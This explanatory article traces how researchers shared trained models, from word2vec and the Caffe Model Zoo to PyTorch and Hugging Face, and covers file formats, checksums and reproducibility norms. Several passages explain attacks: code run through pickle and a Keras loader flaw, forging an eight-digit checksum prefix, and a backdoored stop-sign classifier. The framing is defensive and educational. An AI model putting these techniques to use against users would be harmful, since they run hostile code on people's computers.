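# How machine learning researchers have shared trained models, from personal links to Hugging Face

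## What happens when someone loads a downloaded model?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, called weights. An image classifier, for example, combines the pixels of a photograph with millions of weights in a fixed sequence of calculations to produce a score for each possible label. During training, software runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, anyone who has the weights and knows the sequence of calculations can run the model without training it again. A pre-trained model is one that someone has released for this purpose.

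A model's architecture is the order of its calculations. *Loading models*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest site for sharing models, describes the architecture as a skeleton and a checkpoint as a set of weights that fits it. For example, BERT, a design for processing text, is an architecture, and the download named "google-bert/bert-base-uncased" is a checkpoint for it. People call either one a "model", which causes some confusion because the two are usually distributed separately. The architecture is computer code, while the checkpoint is one or more files that store the weights and sometimes other saved objects.

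A checkpoint can be just a table that pairs names with arrays of numbers. PyTorch is the main framework (a software library that supplies the building blocks of models) for this kind of work, and its developers call this table a state dict and recommend saving only that. For one small layer, PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) lists entries such as "weight", "bias" and "running_mean", each with its values. The instructions for combining these numbers are in the code, not the table.

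People reuse other people's weights mainly because training is expensive. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) noted that image models often needed weeks of computation on many processors. It also reported that these processors were so scarce that the hourly price of a 16-processor machine at Amazon hit its ceiling of $144 two days before the 2017 deadline of NIPS, the field's largest conference. Fine-tuning avoids most of that computation. A researcher takes weights that already detect edges and other common features of images, then retrains some or all of them for a new task, often in a few hours on a single processor. Reuse has since become common. Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

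### From a name to a running model

Suppose a student wants to try a language model and has its name, or a link to it, from a paper or a colleague. If the model is on Hugging Face, the student can pass its name to `from_pretrained`, a function in the company's Transformers library. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, this function downloads any files missing from the computer, saves a copy for next time and loads them. The files include the weights, the vocabulary used to turn text into numbers, and a configuration that records details such as the number of layers.

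Loading means reading the checkpoint from disk and rebuilding the model in memory. The library reads the configuration, picks the Python class that matches the architecture, and builds a model of the right shape with random weights. At this stage the model runs but produces nonsense. The library then deserializes the checkpoint, which means turning the file back into objects in memory, the reverse of the serialization that created it. Finally, it replaces the random weights with the stored ones, and the student can type in a sentence and get a result.

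The student runs one line of code and waits. A stranger's code can run at two points while the model loads. It can run during deserialization, if the checkpoint uses pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. It can also run when the model is being built, if the architecture comes from Python files that the model's author published beside the weights. In both cases the code runs before the model has processed any input.

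### Code inside the checkpoint

PyTorch's save function uses pickle by default. Since version 1.6, it has written a zip archive that stores the large arrays as raw numbers in separate files, along with a small pickle file, `data.pkl`, that describes how they fit together.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to load such files safely, describes how the interpreter works. Many instructions create a value, such as a number or a piece of text, and put it on a stack. Others import a Python function by name, or call a function that is already on the stack and leave the result there. Pickle has these instructions because some Python objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function, for instance one that reads an array from a file. The pickle stores the name of that function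 and the arguments to give it. By default, however, the interpreter will import and call any function that the file names, including ones that have nothing to do with models.

The manual page for Python's *pickle* module gives a harmless one-line example file. The file names `os.system`, a function that passes text to the operating system as a command, and supplies the text "echo hello world". Loading the file prints "hello world" on the screen. The same file with a different command could delete a folder or send a password to another computer.

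Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives an example closer to what a victim would see. It starts with an ordinary pickle that holds the sentence "my friend needs to know this", and adds an instruction to run one line of Python that prints a message. Loading the file prints the message and then returns the sentence exactly as the sender saved it. If the added line had printed nothing, the load would have looked normal. The example also shows that attackers can run their own code even though pickle stores functions only by name. They can name `exec`, a function already on the victim's computer that runs any text as Python.

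Python's developers warn on the same manual page: "Never unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source". They suggest JSON, a plain text format for values and lists, as a safer choice for such data.

A data-only format leaves out the calling of functions altogether. The best-known one for weights is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. Hugging Face's *safetensors* specifies the layout in a few lines. Eight bytes give the length of a header. The header lists each array with its name, its number type, its shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. Everything after the header is the numbers themselves. An array of shape 1 × 16 × 256 in 16-bit numbers, for example, has 4,096 entries and takes up 8,192 bytes. The loading program copies those bytes into memory and gives them the stated shape. The layout has no place for an instruction to call a function, so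 the "hello world" trick has nowhere to go. (PyTorch took another route: since version 2.6 it has by default used a restricted pickle reader that permits only a short list of functions.)

This guarantee is narrower than the word "safe" suggests, because the program that reads the file can still have bugs. In *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the security firm Trail of Bits audited safetensors and reported no high-severity problems and three of medium severity. One finding was that an attacker could append arbitrary data to a file without making it invalid, which made it possible to build a file that was also valid in another format. The format's specification forbids this by requiring the header to account for every byte of the data section.

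A model file that looks like text can also run code when it is loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Keras, another framework, which can save a whole model as a JSON description together with its weights. The description names the model's layers, and the Keras loader looked up each name as a Python object. The researchers wrote a description in which one "layer" was `subprocess.run`, a function that starts other programs. Keras called it during loading, even though the framework had a "safe mode" meant to block untrusted code. This particular flaw was in the loader rather than in the JSON format, and the developers fixed it in version 3.9.

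### Code beside the checkpoint

When a file holds only weights, the code for the architecture has to come from somewhere else. For an established design, that code is already part of a library on the user's computer. But if a research group invents a new design, such as a new way for a language model to keep track of word order, no library contains the code for it yet. Siddiq and colleagues give this as the main reason some authors publish Python files in the same repository as the weights. Without those files, every user would have to code the architecture themselves from the paper.

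When a user agrees to load such a model, the library downloads the Python files and imports them, which runs them. The code has the same privileges as any other program the user starts, so it can read the user's documents and open network connections. One example in the work of Siddiq and colleagues is DeepSeek-R1, a language model from a Chinese laboratory. Its repository included a Python configuration script, and Siddiq and colleagues' sample program for loading the model switched on `trust_remote_code`, the Transformers setting that gives the user's consent to run such files.

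Repository code is plain text that anyone can read before running, whereas the call hidden in a malicious pickle sits inside a binary file that most people would think of as data. Protecting against one doesn't protect against the other, so a repository can store its weights in safetensors and still ship a Python file that steals passwords. Digregorio and colleagues make the same point about weights-only files in general, arguing that they shift the problem of trust to whoever supplies the architecture.

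PyTorch's developers write in their *Security Policy* that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. They recommend distributing weights and code separately and being careful about where the code comes from.

Weights can also do harm without any hidden code. Gu and colleagues trained a street sign classifier that did well in ordinary tests but read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a particular sticker on it. The harmful behavior comes from what the model computes when it runs, so neither a safer file format nor a careful reading of the Python files would reveal it.

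### Four separate questions

Someone about to load a stranger's model might want to know whether the file is intact, who made it, whether its reported results hold, and whether it is safe to load. A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to any other.

To find out whether a file is intact, a user can compare checksums. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the publisher's value matches the one the user computes, the download is the file the publisher described. The match reveals nothing about what the publisher put in it. Gu and colleagues made this observation about the Caffe Model Zoo, an early public list of models for the Caffe framework: an attacker who posted a malicious model there could post a perfectly correct checksum along with it. A mismatch, for its part, need not mean an attack. They found one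 listed model whose checksum did not match the download, and guessed that the author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the value. (The entry had 24 comments. None mentioned the mismatch.)

Establishing authorship requires different evidence, such as a digital signature. On Hugging Face, an author can sign each change to a repository with a private key. The company says the signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. How much the origin should reassure users depends on the author, and even well-meaning authors sometimes unknowingly publish insecure code. An account name is weaker evidence than a signature, because an attacker who takes over a respected researcher's account can publish under that name.

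Reported results are what researchers can check most easily, because they can run the model on test data and compare scores. But the user has to load the model before testing it, so any malicious code in the checkpoint or the repository has already run by the time a score appears. A good score would not be evidence against such code either, because a checkpoint with a hidden call can still load good weights, just as Hugging Face's altered pickle still produced the right sentence.

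A file that loads safely does not necessarily contain a good model. According to the safetensors specification, the format does not check the stored values, which may include infinities and NaN ("not a number"). A file full of NaN values would load without running any code but be useless. A file that loads safely could also come from an unknown author or no longer contain the original weights.

Which of these questions people ask depends partly on norms, the things members of a group expect of each other without being told. Researchers may expect one another to release a paper's weights even where no journal requires it, and may find it a little rude when a colleague insists on inspecting a file before opening it. Norms can differ from written rules. PyTorch's security policy contains a rule, with "MUST" in capitals, that users must never load an untrusted checkpoint with the unrestricted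 pickle reader. That rule would also be a norm only if researchers expected one another to follow it and noticed when someone didn't.

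## How did researchers share trained models before there were hubs?

The simplest way to share a trained model is to put the file on a web page and give people the link. Researchers at Google did this with word2vec, a program that learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word in a large collection of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, so other programs can use the vectors as a rough guide to meaning. The project page, Google Code's *word2vec*, dates from July 30, 2013. It offered the program and a set of trained vectors called `GoogleNews-vectors-negative300.bin.gz`. The researchers had trained these vectors on about 100 billion words of news. The set covers 3 million words and phrases, with 300 numbers for each.

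The page gave no checksum or signature for the file. It did show some sample results, which could serve as a rough test. Someone who asked for the closest matches to "Chinese river" should have seen "Yangtze_River" first, with a score of 0.667376, and a badly damaged file would probably have given a different answer. Apart from that, users had the authors' reputation and Google's web address to go on. (A disclaimer at the bottom of the page said that the project was "NOT a Google product".)

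In 2014, the Visual Geometry Group (VGG) at the University of Oxford released its image classifiers in much the same way, from its own web server. They were improved versions of the networks it had entered in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The 16-layer version, usually called VGG-16, has about 138 million weights and takes up roughly 550 megabytes.

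An image network is harder to share than a set of word vectors because a link to the trained weights is not enough to run it. A word2vec user only has to look up a word to get its vector, but a VGG-16 user also needs the architecture, a version of the software that supports it, and the exact steps for preparing a photograph as input.

### The Caffe Model Zoo

Caffe, a framework for image networks from the University of California, Berkeley, gave researchers a standard way to record these details. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues released the software with "a collection of reference models" (*Caffe*, 2014). The developers then invited others to add their own models, and BAIR, the Berkeley laboratory behind Caffe, published instructions for doing so under the name "model zoo".

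An author sharing a Caffe model started with a folder of text files, some of which described the architecture and training settings. A readme began with labelled fields, such as the name of the weights file and the version of Caffe, then described the training data, modelling choices and license. In one copy of the instructions, Caffe's *model zoo*, the address of the weights and their SHA1 checksum (40 hexadecimal digits computed from the file) are both optional.

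Next, the author ran a script that uploaded the text files to GitHub Gist, a service for posting small files. GitHub keeps the old versions of a Gist, so readers could see what the author had changed. The weights had to be stored elsewhere, and BAIR let the author choose where. The laboratory used its own server, but said the file-sharing service Dropbox "also works fine" as long as the link ended in `?dl=1`. Unlike the model's description on Gist, the weights could sit in a folder where the owner could replace them without leaving a record.

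Finally, the author added the model to a wiki page that anyone could edit. That page, Caffe's *Model Zoo*, eventually listed more than 40 entries, on subjects including car models, hand shapes, yeast cells and high school yearbook portraits. The weights were stored on laboratory pages, Google Drive and GitHub. One face recognition group required visitors to give their details before downloading.

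Berkeley took responsibility for only a few of these models. BAIR distributed four with Caffe and named the person who trained each one. A complete entry, such as the readme for BAIR's copy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, gave the model's address, license and SHA1, and the exact revision of Caffe. Users dealt with the authors for models on the wiki. Some authors were just as careful as BAIR, and the *Vanilla CNN Model*, a network for locating facial landmarks, also came with a SHA1 and a Caffe revision.

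Other frameworks had stricter zoos. MXNet's developers asked contributors to send a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer has to accept. The request had to include a readme confirming that the model reached the accuracy in the original paper. None of the listed requirements dealt with whether the file was safe to open.

To download a Caffe model, a user ran two scripts, one for the Gist and one for the weights. The second survives as *download_model_binary.py* in the Caffe package of the Linux distribution Debian. It read the weights' address and SHA1 checksum from the readme, downloaded the file, and computed its checksum. If the checksums differed, it printed "model did not download correctly! Run this again." The developers evidently expected broken downloads, which were a nuisance with files this large. The script left the mismatched file on disk under its final name, so a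 user who ignored the message could still try to load it.

The script read the labelled fields with `yaml.load`, a function from the PyYAML library. Before 2019, this function could by default call Python functions named in the text it read, much as pickle does. An attacker could therefore have put a command in the readme, and the script would have run it before downloading any weights.

### The entry for VGG-16

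The zoo's entry for VGG-16 is a Gist titled *ILSVRC-2014 model (VGG team) with 16 weight layers*. The account that posted it, ksimonyan, matches the name of Karen Simonyan, who wrote the VGG paper with Andrew Zisserman. The Gist gives the address of the weights on Oxford's server, a link to the license, and a note that the group trained the model in "a custom Caffe-based framework". It also lists the values to subtract from the blue, green and red channels of every pixel (103.939, 116.779 and 123.68) and describes the architecture layer by layer in plain text.

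The model's metadata has no SHA1 checksum. Caffe's download script required that field and would have stopped with an error, even though the instructions listed it as optional. Users had to download the file by hand and had no checksum to verify it against.

The best evidence of who made the file was its address, because only someone with access to Oxford's server could have put it there. But the address began with "http" rather than "https", so the connection was unencrypted, and an attacker who controlled the network along the way could have replaced the file in transit. Readers could tell from GitHub that the owner of the ksimonyan account had written the description, but not who that owner was. The wiki entry wasn't evidence of who made the file, because anyone could add one.

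Simonyan and Zisserman themselves vouched for the results. The Gist lists a top-5 error of 8.1%, which means that the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 8.1% of the test photographs. Running the network on each photograph at three sizes reduced the error to 7.5%.

Users tested these claims in the comments. In March 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, ran the model once per photograph and got a top-5 error of about 11.5%. Another user got nearly the same score and asked why it was worse than the paper's. A third also matched Karpathy's numbers and suggested that the difference came from the elaborate procedure, which none of them had fully reproduced. No one in the thread settled the question. Still, several users had separately downloaded the file and agreed on how it performed, which is better evidence than most entries in the zoo had.

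Other comments dealt with practical problems. In May 2016 one user pointed out that the VGG website allowed commercial use of the model while the Gist prohibited it, although both linked to the same file. (The Gist now just links to the website.) Someone who had come from a Keras version of the model asked whether images should have their colors in the order red, green, blue or the reverse, because the paper and the Gist seemed to give different orders. A network that receives the colors in the wrong order still produces labels, but they are wrong more often. Nobody in the thread asked whether the file was safe to open, and they had little reason to with a Caffe weights file.

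### Copies for other frameworks

People who worked in other frameworks wanted VGG-16 too, so someone had to convert it. Converting a model means reading the arrays out of the original file, arranging them as the new framework expects, and saving them in its format. The MXNet zoo lists VGG-16 with a credit to the Oxford paper and names a different person as the contributor. Models were also converted to Caffe, whose wiki includes a face recognition network from a MATLAB library and an image classifier from MXNet.

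One of these copies was for Lasagne, a Python library for building neural networks. The script *vgg16.py* shows how people used it. A comment at the top gives Simonyan's Gist as the original source, along with the address of a file, `vgg16.pkl`, on Amazon S3, an online storage service. The script rebuilds the layers one at a time, reverses the order of the colors, and subtracts the same three averages listed in the Gist. Lasagne normally flips each filter (a small grid of weights) before applying it, but the script turns this off because Caffe does not flip them. Then it opens the file with `pickle.load` and copies the numbers into the network.

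The new file contained Oxford's VGG-16 weights, but unlike the Caffe file, it was a pickle, so it could run code when someone opened it. People who downloaded "VGG-16" for different frameworks therefore took quite different risks, and they could not tell this from the model's name.

Conversion also made it harder to verify where a model came from. Even if Oxford had published a checksum, it would not have matched the Lasagne copy, and anyone who used that copy also had to trust whoever converted it. License information could become wrong too. The script describes the model as "non-commercial use only", which was the Gist's old wording and not the terms on the VGG website in 2016. Measuring accuracy, as MXNet required, was a good way to catch honest mistakes, since scrambled arrays give poor results, but it would not reveal hidden code.

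### When the links stopped working

Each of these arrangements depended on someone continuing to host a file for free. On March 9, 2018, a visitor to the VGG-16 Gist commented, "Link is broken".

Lasagne's users ran into a different problem. According to the project's readme, reproduced in the software index Ecosyste.ms' *Lasagne recipes*, the owners have switched the storage behind many of the examples to "Requester Pays". Under this setting, the downloader pays for the transfer instead of the person who stores the file. AWS's *Downloading objects from Requester Pays buckets* says that every request must include a marker showing that the sender accepts the charge, and that Amazon rejects any other request with error 403 (access denied). Ordinary links don't include this marker, so they fail. The readme doesn't date the switch, but nobody has changed the repository since October 2022, so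 it happened by then.

Someone with an Amazon account and the right software can still download the files. But the direct address in `vgg16.py` no longer works, and neither do copies of it in tutorials and scripts.

Broken links were a common complaint elsewhere, though some projects fixed them quickly. The first issue filed against Detectron, Facebook's software for finding objects in images, was realwecan's *Download links for ImageNet pretrained weights not working*, which reported 403 errors. Within minutes, the maintainers posted working links and promised a permanent fix. On the forum of fast.ai, an online course, a student asked for help in *Unable to create Vgg16 object (Lesson 1)* after failing to download `vgg16.h5`, the course's copy of VGG-16 for Keras. Another user suggested that the course had changed its links and the student had an outdated copy of the code.

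A dead link is mostly an inconvenience, but it can also leave users unsure whether they have the right file. Someone who can't get a file from its author will look for another copy, perhaps on a stranger's Dropbox. If the author has published a checksum, the user can confirm that the copy is the same file, whoever hosts it. VGG-16's entry had no checksum, so users could only run a copy from elsewhere and see whether the results looked right.

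### A checksum in the file name

PyTorch, which appeared in 2017, had an early download function, `load_url`, that expected the checksum in the file's name, as in `resnet18-5c106cde.pth`. (ResNet-18 is another image classifier.) The part after the hyphen is the beginning of the file's SHA256, a newer kind of checksum with 64 hexadecimal digits. The documentation specified "the first eight or more digits".

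PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.model_zoo* shows how its download function works. The function takes the file name from the end of the web address and looks for that file in a folder on the user's computer. If the file isn't there, the function downloads it under a temporary name, computes its SHA256 hash as the data arrive, and compares the first digits of the hash with the digits in the file name. If they differ, the function deletes the download and stops with an error. If they match, it moves the file into the folder and passes it to `torch.load`, PyTorch's pickle-based reader.

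The function checks the file before loading it, and this order is important with a pickle. But it makes the check only once. If a file with the right name is already in the folder, the function loads it without checking its contents.

How much do eight digits prove? Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values and so represents four bits. Eight digits represent 32 bits, which gives

16^8 = 2^32 = 4,294,967,296

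possible values. If the connection drops halfway or a faulty disk changes a few bytes, the damaged file's checksum is in effect a random draw. It has one chance in about 4.3 billion of starting with the right eight digits. As protection against accidents, this is more than enough.

An attacker, however, can keep trying. Suppose one has built a malicious checkpoint and wants its SHA256 to begin with 5c106cde. The attacker can make tiny changes to the last few weights, too small to affect the model's results, and recompute the checksum after each change until it has the right beginning. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 2^32, so the search takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average. SHA256 reads a file from start to finish in blocks of 64 bytes, so even with a file of tens of megabytes, the attacker can process the unchanged part once and repeat only the end. At ten million attempts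 a second, which is realistic for an ordinary computer, the search would take about seven minutes.

Every additional digit makes the search 16 times longer. Matching all 64 digits would take around 10^77 attempts, which no computer could manage. Caffe's SHA1 check was harder to defeat by this kind of search than PyTorch's eight-digit check, because Caffe's script compared all 40 digits. But in February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA1 value. Their method lets someone prepare a matching pair of files in advance, but not match a file that someone else has already published. The main danger would therefore have been a dishonest author who prepared one harmless version of a model and one harmful one.

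The source of the digits matters at least as much as their number. Torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, stores the addresses of its models, including the expected digits, in its code. Users install that code separately from the weights, so an attacker who broke into the storage alone would have to make a malicious file that matched those digits. But if a stranger posts a link on a forum, both the file and its name come from the stranger, so a match offers no more protection than the correct checksum that Gu and colleagues imagined an attacker posting in the Caffe zoo.

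The naming rule also caused trouble for honest users. The function took any hexadecimal digits between a hyphen and a dot to be a checksum. Given a file called `resnet-50.pth`, it would have expected a SHA256 beginning with "50" and would almost certainly have rejected the download. A plain `model.pth` would have made it crash. (The code did not insist on eight digits either, so an author could have used one digit, which a random file would match one time in 16.)

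PyTorch's developers made the check optional in 2019. PyTorch's *torch.utils.model_zoo* page for version 1.1 still has the naming rule, although the function had by then moved to the module behind PyTorch Hub. A later code change, *A few hub improvements*, added a setting called `check_hash` because "many users don't have control over the naming", so some were writing their own download code to get around the rule. The same page for version 1.3, which the PyTorch Foundation dates to October 10, 2019, no longer includes the rule in its description of the function. By version 1.5.1, PyTorch's *model zoo* page listed the setting as off by default, and it was still off in July 2026, according to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025).

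PyTorch ignores even a valid checksum in a file's name unless the user asks for the check. The reasoning is understandable, since users cannot rename a file on someone else's server, and a rule that pushes them to write their own downloader protects nobody. But the developers could have kept the check on whenever a name contained eight or more hexadecimal digits.

Torchvision checks downloaded model files against the partial checksums in their filenames, and users get an error when the two don't match. In *Hash key error while downloading pretrain model called efficientnet*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user reported this error when loading one of torchvision's own models. The filename contained 3dd342df, but the file's actual checksum started with 7f5810bc. A PyTorch developer reproduced the problem and opened a bug report, and another user hit the same error in January 2024. Installing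 a newer version of torchvision, in which the filename contains 7f5810bc, fixed the error.

So the developers had corrected the label and kept the file. Gu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the Caffe zoo, but here torchvision's check stopped the file from loading. People could not tell from the error alone whether the label was wrong or the file had been swapped, so they needed an answer from someone who knew which file was the right one.

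### Which early files could run code?

The formats of these years fall into two groups, listed by date in the table below. The last column refers to opening the weights file normally, with the software of the time.

| Release | Date | Weights file | Could the file run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec vectors | 2013 | `.bin`, custom binary | No |
| VGG-16 for Caffe | 2014 | `.caffemodel`, protocol buffer | No |
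| VGG-16 for Lasagne | 2015 or later | `.pkl`, pickle | Yes |
| VGG-16 for Keras, from fast.ai | about 2016–2017 | `.h5`, HDF5 | No, if it held only weights |
| VGG-16 for MXNet | about 2017 | MXNet parameter file | No |
| SqueezeNet for Caffe2 | 2017 | protocol buffer | No |
| ResNet-18 for PyTorch | 2017 | `.pth`, pickle | Yes |

The word2vec file format is very simple. The file begins with a line of text that gives the number of words and the length of each vector. It then lists each word, followed by its vector as raw bytes. A program that reads the file only has to copy values.

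Caffe used protocol buffers, a format from Google. A program's developers define in advance which fields a file may contain and their types, and the file then holds field numbers and values. Caffe's fields included layers, their settings and their weights. An attacker could put false values in these fields but had no field for a function call. In the comments on the VGG-16 Gist, one user posted an error message showing that Caffe had failed to parse the file as a "NetParameter", the protocol buffer structure that holds a network.

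The protocol buffer library also limits file size, partly so that a malicious file can't use up the computer's memory. VGG's models were large enough to trigger its warning. When a user asked in the comments how to remove the warning, another explained which line of Caffe's code to edit to raise the limit.

Keras used HDF5, a scientific format for storing arrays. A file that contained only weights was plain data, but Keras could also save a whole model, which could include compiled Python code for a custom layer. Both kinds of file ended in `.h5`, so users could not tell from the name which kind they had.

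The two pickle formats came from frameworks whose users worked in Python, where pickle was already available and could save almost any object in one line. Pickle is older than every framework in the table, and people were pickling models in Python well before 2015, so researchers did not start with safe formats and later give them up. But two of the best-known early releases, the word2vec vectors and the original VGG networks, were in formats that could not run code, so at least some of the people who got used to downloading models did so with files they were right to trust.

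Even when a weights file contained only data, users sometimes had to run a stranger's code. Several entries on the Caffe wiki carry a warning that the models "do not run in any current version" of Caffe. To use them, people had to download, compile and run the author's modified copy of the framework. The entry for Faster R-CNN, an object detector, had instructions to fetch the weights by running a script from the author's repository. Caffe also had a layer type that imported a Python class by name, and some authors supplied the Python files for it.

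Caffe2, Facebook's successor to Caffe, made downloading a model look even more like installing software. One command fetched SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, and placed it among the framework's own Python modules. Users then imported the model by name. The download was a pair of protocol buffers, which were harmless to read. If the command failed, the instructions suggested rerunning it with `sudo`, which gives a program full control over the computer.

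## Why did releasing the trained model become expected?

Nobody required the Oxford group to post the weights of VGG-16, and the authors listed on Caffe's wiki had volunteered their models. By February 2019, many researchers had come to expect a release. When OpenAI withheld the weights of a new language model that month, it published its reasons, and researchers argued about them for months. Many expected releases because they worried about results that nobody could repeat, and because few of them could afford to train such models again. Authors also had a reason to release their models, since people who use a model often cite its paper.

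### The conference checklists

Machine learning researchers often fail to reproduce each other's results. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply, as Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) recount in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. (They add that authors who trusted their own results may have been readier to help.)

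Their report describes how NeurIPS, the conference known as NIPS until 2018, responded to the problem in 2019 with a code policy, a checklist, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. For accepted papers with experiments on a new algorithm, the organizers expected researchers to release code by October 27, 2019, but did not enforce this. Researchers could submit a rewritten version instead of the code they had run, and could leave out private data or commercial software if they explained why.

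Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to the checklist's 17 items when they submitted a paper, and again when they sent in the final version.

| Part of the paper | Items in version 1.2 (March 2019) |
|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | description of the mathematical setting, algorithm or model; analysis of complexity; link to source code, with its dependencies |
| Theoretical claims | statement of the result; assumptions; complete proof |
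| Figures and tables of results | data collection and sample size; link to the dataset or simulator; excluded data and preprocessing; split into training, validation and test data; range and choice of training settings; number of runs; description of the experiments; definition of the measure; error bars; average and variation; computing infrastructure |

No item on the checklist mentioned trained models. The programme was about code, and the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The policy probably helped. But ICML, the second-largest conference, reached 67% that year with its own policy, and without a comparison group the figures can't show how much of the rise would have happened anyway. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code. They looked at the code 2,255 times and found it useful 1,315 times. About a third of reviewers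 found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that any of this improved the papers.

Trained models joined the list a year later. Version 2.0 of *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), dated April 7, has a new section on shared code with five items:

- specification of dependencies (the other software that the code needs)
- training code
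- evaluation code
- "(Pre-)trained model(s)"
- a README file with a table of results and the precise command to produce them

The next day, Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced the same five items as the ML Code Completeness Checklist and reported that they were part of the NeurIPS 2020 code submission process. The checklist came from Papers with Code, a website that collects papers and their code. The site had joined Facebook AI, where Pineau was a managing director, the previous December, so the two lists had closely connected origins.

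Papers with Code's guide for authors, *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020), recommends the five items without requiring them. It gives three reasons to include a trained model. Only the first is about checking the paper, since readers can evaluate the model and see that the results are credible "without having to train afresh". The other two are that readers can fine-tune the model for their own tasks and try it on a few examples to understand what it does.

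To support the list, the Papers with Code team reviewed a random quarter of the official code repositories for NeurIPS 2019 papers. In their published data, 51 of 221 repositories (23%) included a trained model. Some of the others had no model to release because their papers were about statistics or optimization.

The team also found that repositories with more of the five items had more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Python repositories with all five had a median of 196 stars and a mean of 2,664. But there were only 18 of them, and one was PyTorch, with 36,549 stars. Without it, the mean falls to about 672. The median is the better guide, but it can't show that adding a trained model brings attention, because a well-staffed project is likely to have both complete files and many users.

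The guide also includes a README template. Under "Pre-trained Models", the template gives an example Google Drive link to a file called `mymodel.pth`. The `.pth` extension usually means the file is a PyTorch pickle. The guide compares nine places to store such files, including Dropbox and Hugging Face, by version history, size limits and the cost of downloads. It has no advice on file formats or checksums.

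### The cost of training again

Code is enough to repeat an experiment only if the reader can afford to run it. Some researchers objected to the NeurIPS code policy for this reason. Pineau and colleagues replied that other groups had reproduced even the Go program AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months of their release. That is true, but few readers have the equipment to do this. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) pointed out that most of the models it studied came from outside academia, and warned that researchers without large-scale computing would have to give up good ideas.

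For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their access to GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the computation in training. A typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them, or train small ones. Only 17% pre-trained language models or similar systems from scratch, and those models had under a billion weights. The percentages are rough because they recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups.

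They then measured how long it would take to repeat the training of several well-known models. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days. With carefully tuned software, four A100s (GPUs that cost about $19,000 each) could do it in 18 days. The team presented this as good news, since many academics had assumed they could not pre-train models. But the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights would take 170 days on the same four GPUs, so a student who wants to test an idea on that model will download the checkpoint instead of training it.

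### What a checkpoint can confirm

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raises an image classifier's accuracy from 83% to 85%, and the researchers release the improved model. Readers can run it on the same test images. If it scores 85%, they can rule out a typo or an invented score in the paper.

The reader still does not know whether the new method caused the improvement. The authors might have used more training data than they described, or accidentally trained on the test images. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), which discusses such cases, says it is "hardly possible" to know from the weights alone which data and training procedure produced them. Testing the model on new images could show that it had memorized the old ones, but would not reveal undisclosed training data that was otherwise legitimate.

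Authors can also train a model many times and release only the best result. If scores vary between runs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best of 20 runs will on average beat a typical run by

1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9 percentage points,

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws, measured in standard deviations. Almost half of the two-point improvement could come from this selection. The checkpoint would reproduce the selected score every time, and readers who followed the paper's instructions would keep getting lower ones.

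CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with text. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, researchers first credited its gains to its contrastive loss, the formula that scores the matches during training. Controlled experiments three years later showed that the loss contributed less than they had thought. OpenAI had released CLIP's weights, and many people used them, but finding the cause of the gains required training other models for comparison.

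A checkpoint is good evidence for a model's reported score but does much less to support a scientific claim about training. Some companies release checkpoints because they can back up a score without revealing their training code. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe releasing the weights and the code to run them as a compromise that the field usually accepts from these companies.

### Credit for releasing

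Several studies have found that papers with code get more citations. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, found that the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers consistently came with code. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, found higher citation rates both for papers with code and for papers he had managed to reproduce. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 had, on average, more than twice as many citations as those without.

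None of this shows that releasing code causes citations. Authors may put more work into the code for their best papers, and large laboratories may be better at both releasing and promoting their work. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, found no robust citation advantage for open papers after removing a few heavily cited ones on Portuguese language processing. Even without proof, noticing that the famous papers have code is enough to persuade an author to release a model.

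These comparisons are about code, and there is less evidence on weights. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted which repositories other authors acknowledged in their own code, and found that the top 20% received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. From the top repositories, they concluded that much recent progress builds on large general-purpose models whose weights are available. A released model can collect many acknowledgements because hundreds of groups can fine-tune it, and each has to name it. Hubs also display download counts, which authors can cite in grant applications.

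### The dispute over GPT-2

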